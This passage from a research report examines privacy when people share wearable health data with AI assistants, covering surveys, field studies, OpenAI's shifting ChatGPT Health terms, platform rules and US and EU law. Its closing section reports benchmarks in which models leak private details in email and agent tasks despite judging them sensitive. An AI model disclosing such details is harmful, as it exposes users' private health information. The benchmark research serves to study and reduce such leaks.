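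In the German interviews, one participant wondered, "what can one really do with the data?" She was asking about research, but her question suggests that she hadn't thought much about what could be inferred from it. Neither study tested what participants knew. Either study could have asked wearers to guess whether a company could infer pregnancy, infection or drinking from their readings, then compared the guesses with actual results, such as those of Apple's researchers.

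To find out whether knowledge changes people's views, researchers could ask wearers to rate a transfer of sleep and step data, tell half of them what the data can reveal, and then ask everyone again. If only the informed group became less accepting, their earlier acceptance depended partly on not knowing this. If neither group changed, the informed wearers might have known already, might not care, or might feel that objecting is pointless, so researchers would still need to ask them why.

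The explanation would also have to be accurate about errors. People would probably be more frightened if told only that a watch "can detect illness" than if also told that the detector wrongly flags many healthy weeks. But false alarms are also a reason to object, since an employer could treat someone as ill or pregnant because of one.

### Giving health information to a chatbot

Two American polls from 2026 asked about sharing health information with AI tools, but neither asked specifically about wearable data. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. About a third of adults had used AI for health advice in the past year, and 41% of those users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors'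 notes.

Of the people who had uploaded something, 65% were concerned about its privacy, but only a quarter were very concerned. This is the usual attitude-behaviour gap, in which people share data despite their concerns. Somebody can consistently be somewhat concerned about sending a blood test to a chatbot and still think it worthwhile. Szeto and colleagues' respondents were similarly both worried and willing.

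Some users also had few alternatives. Among people who had turned to AI for health advice, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. If these users upload their test results, they may do so more because medical care is expensive than because they consider sharing the results appropriate.

Embarrassment seems to lead people to chatbots as often as it holds them back. In KFF's poll, 36% of AI health users said feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason for using AI. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 18% of Americans, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. As in the Chinese study, they probably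 want privacy from people they know, not from the chatbot company.

Pew also asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Of these users, 29% were extremely or very comfortable, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

For its December 2025 survey, Rock Health asked respondents who they would be willing to share their health data with. Their answers give a very different impression of similar people.

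| Recipient | People who use AI chatbots for health | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care provider | 56% | 71% |
| Health technology company | 23% | 11% |
| Consumer technology company | 15% | 4% |

AI users were more willing than non-users to share with companies and less willing to share with providers, but they still favoured providers by a wide margin. Rock Health also asked about AI companies, using ChatGPT's developer as the example, but its article gives no figure for them. The closest available comparison is between the 15% who would share with a consumer technology company and the 71% in Pew's survey who were at least somewhat comfortable sharing with a chatbot.

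Part of this gap must come from differences between the questions. Rock Health's definition of health data included medical records and genetic information, while someone answering Pew may have pictured typing in a few symptoms. It is also easier to say "somewhat comfortable" than to agree to share. Who the named recipient is probably matters too, since a chatbot is easier to mistake for a private tool than a company is.

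A poll could test whether naming the product or the company changes people's answers by asking half its respondents about ChatGPT and the other half about OpenAI, with everything else the same. It would also need to specify what data is shared and how it may be used. A wearer who says she is comfortable "sharing health information with a chatbot" might be thinking of writing that she slept badly on Tuesday, or of connecting a ring that holds three years of heart rates. Designers could use the answers if the poll instead asked whether OpenAI may read 14 nights of sleep times to answer one question, and separately whether it may keep them afterwards.

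## Studies of people using assistants with their own data

In several studies, people connected their own wearable data to a language-model assistant, in some cases for weeks. Unlike polls, these studies record what people actually share. They reveal less about whether people find the sharing appropriate, because the researchers were mainly testing whether the assistants worked.

Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025) tested a sleep chatbot called HealthGuru on people wearing Oura rings (*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*). This study is the closest to the case of the woman with 14 nights of bad sleep. At Stanford University, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) built an exercise coach that reads Apple Health (*GPTCoach*), and Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) put a later version into an app for daily use (*Bloom*). Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues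 (2026) gave a stress-support chatbot a memory of each user's ring data (*MEM-STRESS*).

| Assistant | People who shared readings | Length | Data shared | Privacy arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGuru | 16 | Eight weeks | Sleep, pulse, stress and activity from an Oura ring, plus location | Participants told not to type in anything sensitive |
| GPTCoach | 16 | One hour | Three months of Apple Health records | Participants told twice that a chatbot would have access |
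| Bloom | 54, of whom 26 had the chatbot | Four weeks | Steps, workouts and heart rate from an Apple Watch, plus the three months before | Participants could switch off any type of data |
| MEM-STRESS | 30 of 60 | Four weeks | About 160 measurements a day from an Oura ring | University's contract kept the data out of model training |

### What participants got in return

Each participant in the sleep study used HealthGuru for 20 days and a plainer chatbot for another 20, in varying order. The ring recorded 22 more minutes of sleep a night with HealthGuru. That result is shaky because Wang and colleagues report the same test statistics for sleep as for daily activity, and the figures fit a sample of 11 better than one of 16. Both chatbots could read the ring data, so any extra sleep came from better advice and doesn't measure what people gain by sharing their data.

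In the Bloom study, all participants shared Apple Watch data, and the researchers randomly chose which of them got a chatbot. Across both groups, the proportion getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%, but the chatbot group showed no clear advantage in steps or exercise time. People with the chatbot reported a larger rise in the belief that their activity was good for them (1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for those without it) and spent 5.6 times as long in the app.

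Of the four studies, only MEM-STRESS compared an assistant that had wearable data with one that didn't. In the final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised the chatbot's tailored replies, compared with 14% of the group without rings. Perceived stress fell by 14% in the ring group and 4% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. People also partly chose their own groups, since only one of the two recruitment flyers offered a ring. The best-supported benefit of sharing is therefore that answers feel more personal. It is unclear whether sharing improves people's health.

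### What people told the assistants

GPTCoach's users rated their comfort sharing concerns with it at 4.8 out of 5 on average. Many readily mentioned health conditions or aspects of their identity. One had stopped seeing a doctor who made her feel threatened about her weight, and said the chatbot "doesn't feel threatening at all". Like users of the Chinese health chatbot, she was probably comparing it with a person who might judge her, not thinking about OpenAI, whose model processed the conversation. A researcher also supervised the whole session.

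Participants also disclosed things that wearables don't record. A Bloom user said in an interview that she was recovering, mentally and physically, from a car accident, and compared the chatbot's encouragement with her therapists'. In Shimgekar and colleagues' study, the chatbot told one participant that their body showed signs of stress and poor recovery. The participant replied that the extra activity "was spent on travel and tourism with my partner rather than work". The ring had recorded only movement and pulse, but to correct the chatbot's interpretation, the participant disclosed a trip, a partner and some guilt about work.

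Jörke and colleagues, who built GPTCoach, warned that a conversation may lead people to disclose more than they intended. They also noted that someone could agree to share body temperature without knowing that it can reveal a pregnancy. GPTCoach let people control access to their data but did little to explain what each type could reveal.

People who connect a wearable may type less. In the stress study, the ring group wrote fewer words than the other group. One member of the ring group liked that the chatbot "didnt need me to explain too much about how I am feeling." Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the ring data may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection. If so, the lower word count may not reflect caution, since participants were disclosing at least as much as before, though the ring's data determined what they disclosed.

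The studies recorded few limits on disclosure, partly because of their design. Wang and colleagues had told people to leave out sensitive content, so the chat logs can't show what people would have chosen to hold back. Bloom's users could turn off heart rate or any other source, but the published summary of findings doesn't mention whether anyone did. *Talking to Your Data* (2026) describes a pilot in which five people discussed an invented person's records with an assistant, partly because of the privacy constraints on using their own.

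Questions about privacy are also largely missing from the surveys. Wang and colleagues asked about accuracy, motivation and usability, and the Bloom team used a dozen questionnaires on exercise, health and the app, but neither lists a measure of whether the data sharing seemed appropriate. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes a four-day trial in which 20 university students discussed their readings with a chatbot over WhatsApp. They rated their health data as more accessible afterwards (4.0 out of 5, up from 2.2), but that rating doesn't measure whether they minded sending the data through a messaging company.

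### Volunteers and university researchers

All 30 people in the ring group of the stress study connected their rings, but this is weak evidence of how many people would do so outside a study, because these participants had volunteered and would receive 60 euros for completing it. The Bloom team picked 188 eligible people, but only 56 enrolled, even though the study paid at least $126. Some of the other 132 may have been unwilling to hand over months of health data, or they may have been too busy for the interviews and surveys.

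Those who do take part in these studies have good reasons to trust the recipient. An ethics board has approved the study, a consent form states the purpose, and data collection ends on a known date. Wang and colleagues also told participants how to revoke the chatbot's access to their rings. Under contextual integrity, these are stricter transmission principles than consumer products usually offer, so people who accept them might still object to a company receiving the same readings.

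### Health questions by the million

Company figures cover far more people but include less detail about them. OpenAI's count of more than 300 million people a week includes anyone who asks ChatGPT about a lab result or how to prepare for an appointment. The company hasn't said how many of them have connected a wearable. Some may be asking about someone else's health, such as a friend's rash, or asking a general question that discloses nothing about anyone.

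*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of chat logs in which up to one in five queries to AI chatbots concerned medical knowledge, and close to 20% of health conversations involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. On one platform, health and wellness made up over a quarter of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, more than any other topic. These studies classify conversations by topic, so they show that people discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots but not whether users expect the company to keep what they say.

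Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, also ran the largest study of wearable owners talking to an assistant. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini, Google's language model. The versions that interviewed users before suggesting a diagnosis were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users decide what to mention. Users therefore had a practical reason to disclose more, but how much they disclosed also depended on how much the chatbot asked.

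The researchers then labeled each person with the chatbot's top diagnosis and compared the labels with more than 500,000 days of wearable data. Influenza and other acute infections showed up clearly in the readings. Breda and colleagues suggest that such patterns could one day prompt the chatbot to start a conversation with someone who seems to be falling ill. Participants had consented to the research, but a person who described a cough to find out its cause also helped develop a way to detect illness in other people.

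### How the attitude-behaviour gap arises

The woman who connects her ring to ChatGPT could produce a gap between her stated attitude and her behaviour in four steps.

1. A pollster asks how concerned she is about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. She thinks of hackers and insurers, and answers "somewhat concerned".
2. A month later, after two weeks of bad sleep, she asks ChatGPT why she is tired. ChatGPT asks whether it may use her health data, once or always.
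3. She agrees, and a few seconds later she has an answer. Nothing bad happens that she can see.
4. A researcher compares the poll with her decision and concludes that she doesn't act on her concerns.

The conclusion in step 4 holds only if the poll and the permission request cover the same flow of information. The pollster asked about medical information in general, for any use and with any consequence, while ChatGPT's request covered one use with an obvious benefit. Many studies also measure worry and sharing in different people, so the people who worry may not be the ones who share.

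### Four explanations for the gap

Concern about privacy seems to stop some people from sharing medical information with AI tools. In KFF's poll, people who had uploaded such information were less likely to be concerned about its privacy than adults in general. If people didn't mean what they told pollsters, those who share would be as concerned as everyone else. However, uploading without any visible harm could also have reassured people afterwards. It is also easy to tell a pollster that privacy matters, and many who say so may rarely think about it.

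Others may share because they lack information, like the Chinese participants who didn't hear about model training, or because they lack alternatives, like the people in KFF's poll who turned to AI because of the cost of a doctor. Neither reason explains sharing in the field studies very well, since participants had signed consent forms that described the data collection, and the stress study excluded people with a clinical mental health diagnosis or substantial distress. They could still have been unaware of what a chatbot can infer from the data, such as what their temperature reveals, even if they knew it could read that data.

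There is better evidence that people respond to an immediate benefit and discount a distant harm. Loerakker and colleagues studied a chatbot from the fitness company WHOOP. According to the Bloom paper's summary, they call the exchange "give and take" because users had to supply context before they got useful insight. The interviews in the Fitbit study worked in much the same way. A person who withholds a symptom gets a worse answer immediately, while any harm from disclosing it may come years later or never.

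The benefit people get explains why they connect a wearable better than why they leave it connected. Bloom's chatbot users spent about seven minutes a day in the app at first, but only about two and a half by the end of the fourth week. Participants in the sleep study also reported that their curiosity wore off. If people kept sharing only for the benefit, they should disconnect as they lose interest, but a connector can keep passing on readings after they stop asking questions. A company's count of connected accounts may therefore include people who have forgotten about the connection.

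The fourth explanation is that people often aren't contradicting themselves, because they judge one flow of data when they chat and another when they answer a survey. The American ChatGPT users gave low ratings to other organisations receiving their chats, while the field-study participants, like the older adults studied by Viranda and colleagues, were considering an assistant that used their data to support them. Even people who had just used the Chinese health chatbot objected more to scenarios in which someone passed the information on.

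This explanation fits the most findings, but it can't account for everyone. KFF asked about information given to AI tools, and its worried uploaders had given such information themselves. Some may have worried that the data would be passed on to others, but others probably disliked giving it to the tool and did so anyway because they wanted an answer. The immediate benefit better explains the behavior of this second group. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking users, just after they grant access, how they feel about the assistant reading their data, keeping it and passing it on.

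### Why use doesn't prove approval

When the woman lets ChatGPT read her sleep data, her choice shows that, given what she knew that evening, she preferred an answer based on her data to one without it. That doesn't mean she approves of the company keeping the data, inferring a pregnancy from it or sending it to her running partner. Researchers may learn little even from her later use of the feature. ChatGPT asks permission each time by default, but she can turn the requests off by choosing "always allow". ChatGPT can then consult her records to suggest a restaurant without her making a decision that researchers could count.

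Companies can also draw conclusions from people's behaviour that it doesn't support. Before July 2026, a limited group of users had a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI concluded that moving to a separate space was an unnecessary step and let ChatGPT use connected health data throughout the product, with the user's permission. But people may have had other reasons for not using the space. Some may not have thought of a question about a recipe as a health question, and others may have avoided the space because they didn't want ChatGPT to use their records.

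The terms can also change after someone has connected. At the July launch, OpenAI said it would not train its foundation models on conversations that use connected Apple Health data, whatever the user's settings. Under its November privacy notice, those settings determine whether the company may use such conversations to improve its models. Someone who connected a watch in July and never looked at the settings again still counts as a user, but her decision to connect can't be evidence that she accepts the November terms.

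## What ChatGPT and other products promise, and what the law requires

OpenAI changed the terms for sharing wearable data with ChatGPT at least three times in 2026. American law lets OpenAI set most of these terms but limits how it can break or change its promises.

### From a separate space to every conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), posted on 7 January, described a separate space for health within ChatGPT. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to answer a health question, but health information would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". Users had to give apps they had already connected to ChatGPT permission again before those apps could work in the health space.

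OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models, the general models behind ChatGPT, on these conversations, but its wording was inconsistent. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the January version, ruled out training in one answer but only "by default" in another, which is a weaker promise because a default can change. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) used the weaker wording on launch day.

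In July OpenAI removed the separation because early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the space. It also strengthened its promise about training, saying it would not train on connected data, or on conversations that used it, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT".

In January, ChatGPT's memories from health chats stayed in the health space, but since July they can shape later chats on any topic. OpenAI explains that users can restore part of the old separation by creating a project for health conversations and limiting its memory to that project.

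On 14 September the company stopped asking for permission each time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, someone who makes a new connection and leaves the settings alone lets ChatGPT use the data whenever it is relevant. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip the requests. (July's similar figure counted conversations, not users.)

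A majority's choice is a fair reason for a default, but asking too often is an easier mistake to correct than asking too little. Someone who dislikes being asked can turn the requests off the first time she sees one, while someone who would have wanted them may never find out that ChatGPT consulted her sleep record. New connections also use the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. If she has allowed all actions because she wanted help with her calendar, the same permission now covers her heart rate. Contextual integrity gives a good reason to object, since she made that choice with a different kind of information in mind.

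### The November clause

The privacy notice dated 19 November limits OpenAI's promise on training to synced data. The promise no longer covers material drawn from that data or conversations that refer to it. OpenAI says these "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings".

| | January | July | Mid-September | 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT may use connected data | Health space only | Any conversation | Any conversation | Any conversation |
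| Requests for permission to use it | None within the space | Each time, by default | None by default for new connections, except for sensitive actions | Same as September |
| Training on synced data | No | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use it | No, though one answer added "by default" | No, whatever the setting | No, whatever the setting | Depends on the setting |
| Targeting ads with those conversations | No | No | No | Not mentioned |

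The last row shows that OpenAI's promise about advertising has narrowed. In July, OpenAI ruled out using either the connected data or the conversations to target ads. Its November notice rules this out only for the synced data. This isn't evidence that OpenAI uses health conversations for advertising.

It is not clear when the clause on training first appeared. The notice shows the date of its latest update, but that update could have changed something else. A help page that already described September's new default still contained the July promise, so OpenAI probably added the clause later, unless it was slow to correct the page. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that OpenAI updated the notice alongside the Android launch.

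OpenAI gave usage figures to justify the changes in July and September. In its notice for the November change, it gave only a purpose, "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant", and didn't mention the promise that the change replaces. The permission is broader than that purpose because it covers improving OpenAI's models in general. A user might accept OpenAI using her questions about tiredness to help other tired people, but not to build a better shopping assistant.

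### What the clause covers

If the woman asks why she is tired, ChatGPT might answer with a table of her bedtimes and hours of sleep for all 14 nights. The synced record isn't used for training, but the conversation now contains the same figures. The promise about synced data therefore mainly protects readings that never come up in the conversation, such as last winter's workouts. It is unclear from the notice whether readings that ChatGPT retrieved but didn't write out count as part of the conversation.

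ChatGPT trains on users' chats unless they opt out. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes two ways to do so, a switch called "Improve the model for everyone" and a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says either one is enough, but opting out doesn't affect data the company has already used. In September, some people on the forum Hacker News complained that the switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several European users said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The forum posts can't show how common the problem is, or whether some of those users had misremembered their settings.

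The November clause allowed training on users' conversations about their connected data unless they had already turned the switch off.

Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, could also mislead users about their privacy. These chats disappear from the ordinary chat history and open with a four-digit code. The lock keeps out a partner who picks up the phone, but it doesn't change the settings for retention and model improvement.

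Partners' promises can also become outdated. b.well, which supplied medical records to the January version, tells patients in an undated page, *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, that their data is used only for their real-time conversations and doesn't train AI models. A patient who read that page today would not learn about the November clause.

### The parameter that changed

All three changes altered the transmission principle. In July the condition changed from "only in the health space" to "anywhere, with permission". In September it changed from permission each time to standing permission, and in November from "only to help me" to "to help me and improve the models, unless I object". If use counts as a separate parameter, as Datta has urged, the November change falls under use. The sender, subject, recipient and the readings she had connected stayed the same, though OpenAI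 may now learn from ChatGPT's conclusions about those readings as well as from the readings themselves.

A poll asking whether people were comfortable sharing sleep data with OpenAI would have applied equally to the January and November terms. The permission screen on a wearer's phone would also have looked the same under both, because it names ChatGPT and the types of data, and neither changed.

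Another change is that ChatGPT can now start the exchange, by sending an update when it detects a new trend in someone's health data. None of the five parameters captures this neatly. Since November, Health has also worked with dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which continue tasks between conversations. A woman who agreed to have her question answered may find that ChatGPT brings up her sleep before she does.

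### Which companies let an AI read their data

Makers of wearables and fitness apps set their own terms for developers. *Can You Feed Wearable Data to an AI?* (Budhraja, 2026) compares six sets of these terms as they stood on 28 August. Budhraja's company, Sahha, passes wearable data from many sources to its customers, so it has a stake in the rules, but the comparison quotes the terms at length.

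| Source of the data | May an outside AI answer questions from it? | May an outside company train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strava | No | No |
| Oura | Yes, for a company that deals directly with the user and has consent; no, for an intermediary | No |
| Garmin | Yes, with a prominent notice and explicit consent | Yes, on the same conditions |
| WHOOP | No rule on AI | No rule on AI |
| Google Health API | No rule on AI | No rule on AI |
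| Apple Health | No rule on AI | No rule on AI |

Strava, the app for recording runs and bike rides, has the strictest rule. It forbids developers from putting its data in a model's context window, the text the model processes before it answers. A company would break this rule by letting an assistant comment on a user's run, even if it never trained a model on anyone's data.

Oura lets developers give a user's readings to an AI model to produce an answer, but they may not store the readings or turn them into embeddings, the numerical summaries that let software search old records. Budhraja points out that this restriction is hard to reconcile with a coach whose selling point is remembering the user's last six months.

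Even without rules on AI, developers face limits on how they use health data. Google forbids developers to pass its users' data to advertising platforms or data brokers, even without names attached. Apple forbids the use of its health data for advertising and for what it calls "use-based data mining". One of its rules makes an exception, with permission, for improving health management or for health research. Budhraja thinks training a model could count as data mining, though Apple doesn't define the term. If it does, OpenAI's stated aim of a better health assistant would fit the exception more easily than general model improvement would.

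Which company's rules apply depends on the route the data takes to the assistant. Strava can write a run into Apple Health, and an app that collects it there never uses Strava's own interface, so Strava's ban doesn't obviously apply. The woman's Oura data reaches ChatGPT by the same route, under Apple's rules. Oura's definition of an intermediary includes data obtained by "any other means", which could complicate matters for a company that has also signed Oura's agreement. One company's contract forbids the transfer and another's allows it, but it is hard to see why a wearer would care about the difference, since the run, the runner and the assistant are the same on both routes.

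Strava and Oura both make an exception for AI that connects through a server the company runs, and Oura sells its own AI adviser. The companies may want to keep rivals out, or to take responsibility for what happens to the data. Budhraja concedes that the terms fit either motive.

In July 2026, Samsung's health app instead began asking users directly for consent to AI training, through a separate switch. The consent covers steps, sleep, body measurements, prescriptions, diagnoses and menstrual cycles, and it allows people as well as software to review the data. This is clearer than a general setting about improving models because users can see that it concerns their health. But at first, users who refused seemed to lose data syncing. Samsung explained the next day that refusing deletes only the copy it keeps for training. Anyone who agreed before then may have done so to keep the app working.

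### One sleep record under American law

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, applies only to health plans, most doctors and hospitals, clearinghouses that process claims, and the contractors that handle data for them. It does not cover a ring maker that sells to the public, or OpenAI when it offers ChatGPT to consumers, although many Americans probably assume that HIPAA protects anything medical. OpenAI says on its help page for the January version that HIPAA does not apply to that version.

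The woman's 14 nights of data can therefore gain legal protection and lose it again. HIPAA doesn't cover the record while it is with Oura, on her phone, or with OpenAI after she uploads it. If she sends it to her doctor, the doctor's copy is covered but the other copies still aren't. If the clinic then analyses it with ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations that OpenAI says supports HIPAA compliance, the record is back on OpenAI's systems with legal protection that her own upload never had. If she asks the clinic to send her medical file to a consumer app, HIPAA doesn't cover the copy the app receives.

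HIPAA generally covers the readings a workplace wellness programme collects if the programme is part of the company's health plan, but not if the employer runs it directly. An employee may never see the paperwork that determines which applies.

HIPAA also permits more sharing than people may expect. A doctor can share information with an insurer to get paid without asking the patient, and anyone can use records stripped of identifying details under HIPAA's standards. Bringing ChatGPT under HIPAA would restrict disclosure and add security duties, but it wouldn't give the woman control over every use. In November 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would extend similar protections to data from smartwatches and health apps.

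The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, fills part of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that hold a *personal health record*, an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. Since a 2024 amendment, the rule has expressly covered apps that track fitness and sleep. Health in ChatGPT, which combines Apple Health data with hospital records, seems to fit the definition.

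Such a company must tell the people affected about a breach within 60 days, and must also tell the commission. A breach includes a disclosure that the person didn't authorise, even if no hacker was involved. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the prescription-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the commission accused it of passing users' health information to Facebook, Google and others. The rule would matter if ChatGPT's maker sent the woman's sleep record to an advertiser. It fits the November clause less well, because under that clause the company reuses data it already holds.

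The commission can treat a company's broken promise as deceptive, and it also objects to some rewritten promises. In 2023 it accused the genetic-testing company Vitagene of changing its privacy policy to allow more sharing and applying the new terms to people who had sent their DNA under the old ones. Vitagene paid $75,000. In 2024 the commission warned companies seeking AI training data that quietly changing their terms could break the law.

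It's unclear whether that reasoning applies to OpenAI, because its notice doesn't specify whether the clause covers conversations from before the change, when the company had promised not to train on them. Applying the clause only to new conversations, after a clear warning, would be much easier to defend. OpenAI says only that it "may provide you with additional notice" of material changes, for example by email.

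Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, goes furthest in protecting the sleep record. It covers *consumer health data*, which includes vital signs, bodily functions and anything a company infers about someone's health from other information. If a model infers a pregnancy from step counts and wrist temperature, that inference is health data, even if the step counts alone would not be. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the data it collects may fall under the act and a similar law in Nevada.

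A company covered by the Washington act may collect health data to provide what the customer asked for. For other purposes it needs consent, and it needs fresh consent before using the data for a purpose it hadn't disclosed. Consent has to be a clear, voluntary, opt-in act, and accepting general terms of use doesn't qualify. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Customers can demand that the company delete their data, and they can sue.

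The woman asked for an answer to her question, and improving OpenAI's models plainly isn't necessary to provide one. Under the act, a setting that is on by default therefore looks like weak evidence of consent. OpenAI could reply that its notice discloses the purpose, that users can switch the setting off, and that a conversation stripped of identifying details is no longer health data about anyone. The last argument is the most promising, but it holds only if the details are actually gone, and a chat that mentions a sick baby, a night shift and a half-marathon may identify someone without containing her name.

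### The same record in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers health data regardless of who holds it. It classes health data as a special category, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, the usual exception is explicit consent.

Sleep times and step counts don't always qualify as health data. In 2015 the EU's data-protection authorities advised that raw readings become health data when someone can use them, alone or combined with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health. An assistant draws such a conclusion when it reads 14 nights of sleep data to explain someone's tiredness. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's highest court also held that the law's special category of data includes sensitive facts that an organisation can infer indirectly.

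The GDPR also requires a company to collect data for stated purposes and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with them. For ordinary data, companies often rely on their own "legitimate interests" when they train AI models, but that ground doesn't lift the ban on processing health data. The same court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. An American-style default, in which a company trains on conversations until the user objects, would therefore be difficult to justify for conversations about a European's sleep record.

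OpenAI doesn't offer the connection in Europe, so it hasn't had to justify it there. The January version excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the current one is available only in the United States. OpenAI gave no reason in its launch posts. Europeans can still type in their hours of sleep or upload a screenshot, and the GDPR covers that data too.

European law allows some reuse of health data. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that takes effect in stages, will let researchers and companies apply from 2029 to use health data for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. The data can come from wellness apps as well as hospitals. People can opt out, but nobody has to ask them first. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. This division between allowed and banned uses roughly matches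 how the Flemish participants ranked the purposes.

### Oura, Palantir and the wrong recipient

In August 2025 Oura announced that it would make rings in Texas for the US Department of Defense. The software for its military customers would run on a secure hosting service from Palantir, a data-analysis company that also works for American intelligence and immigration agencies. Claims soon spread on social media that Oura was handing its customers' data to Palantir and the government, and some wearers said they would give up their rings.

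Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, replied that the commercial relationship was small and had come with a business Oura had bought. He said the military system was separate and that neither Palantir nor the government could see ordinary customers' data. If so, only military users' readings would pass through Palantir's hosting service, and the transfer that people objected to never took place.

The reaction is still informative because people objected to a recipient and what it might do, not to the ring, the readings or Oura's own access. This fits the wearable studies better than the American chatbot experiment, in which the recipient made no measurable difference. The reaction is weak evidence of how many wearers agreed, since people who weren't bothered had no reason to post.

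Hale could describe who had access in 2025, but customers of any such company can't check its internal systems, and a court can order it to hand over records. OpenAI's notice also allows disclosure to comply with a legal obligation.

### Character.AI and the sale of a company

Data can also reach a new recipient when a company is sold. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, user data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

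Under contextual integrity, such a sale creates a new flow of information even if the privacy policy stays the same. People who confided in one company didn't choose the buyer, which may have different reasons for wanting what they wrote. Supporters of the sale can argue that the buyer simply replaces the seller, so the transfer is hardly new, and that users want their companions to keep working, which is impossible without the old conversations.

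American law mostly accepts these transfers. If selling personal information would break a bankrupt company's privacy policy, the court generally has to appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale. A policy that permits transfers avoids that step. Washington's act doesn't count the transfer of health data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, as long as the new owner complies with the act, so the company doesn't need consumers to sign an authorisation.

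OpenAI says that it doesn't sell personal data, and its health notice also allows disclosure "in connection with a business transaction". These statements can both be true, but the second allows a buyer to acquire the record of a woman who connected her ring, even though she might reasonably read the first as a promise that nobody else will ever own it. Her most reliable protection would be to disconnect Apple Health and delete the conversations before any sale, but she would have to hear about the sale in time.

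## Tests of how assistants handle wearable data

OpenAI's terms limit what the company may do with a woman's sleep record, but they don't determine whether ChatGPT mentions the record when she asks it to send her running partner a training plan. To test what an assistant discloses, researchers give it invented personal data, a role and a task, then compare what it shares with what the task needs.

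For the training plan, the assistant might hold 14 facts about a fictional runner. Four are necessary for the plan, such as her free mornings and her longest recent run. The other ten include her weight and which nights she slept badly. If the assistant shares three of the four necessary facts and two of the other ten, it scores 75% for usefulness and 20% for leakage. Researchers need both scores because an assistant that shared nothing would score 0% for leakage but also 0% for usefulness.

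Most of these tests measure leakage in the assistant's output. They don't measure exposure, the data that enters its input, because the researchers make all 14 facts available to the model before it responds. Even a perfect leakage score therefore wouldn't show that the company behind the model had received only the data the user thought appropriate.

### Knowing a norm and following it

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time in ConfAIde, an early test of what models treat as appropriate to share. In PrivacyLens, a 2024 test, models acted for a user, for example by answering an email. According to Kodathala and colleagues, two strong models leaked private information in 26% to 39% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

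Those models are long out of date, but the PrivacyLens cases also revealed a gap between what models judge to be sensitive and what they share. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, reran the cases and found that a model classed the private details as sensitive 98% of the time yet leaked them in 33% of cases. When it leaked them, its written reasoning focused on finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy. An assistant's answer about whether a manager should know how someone slept may therefore be a poor guide to what it will put in an email to the manager.

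Wang and colleagues then had models list the information flows in each task, using the five parameters, and judge each flow before writing. GPT-4o's leakage fell from 33% to 8%, and its helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a 0-to-3 scale. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information in 36 of 493 cases. It had misjudged the flow in 18 of those cases, and in another 11 it had judged the flow correctly but included the detail anyway.

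Leaks were more common when assistants used working software. For PrivacyLens-Live, the same team rebuilt 150 cases with functioning Gmail and Notion tools. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 26% of the live runs, compared with 17% when it worked from a prepared record of the earlier steps. Failed and repeated searches cluttered the live runs, and an assistant could find a confidential strategy but miss the public presentation it was supposed to share. An assistant searching wearable records could plausibly make a similar mistake, such as finding a weight reading instead of the workout it needed.

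### A gatekeeper that computes the answer

AskWearables, the gatekeeper that Kodathala and colleagues built, takes much of the disclosure decision away from the assistant. It handles a question in four steps.

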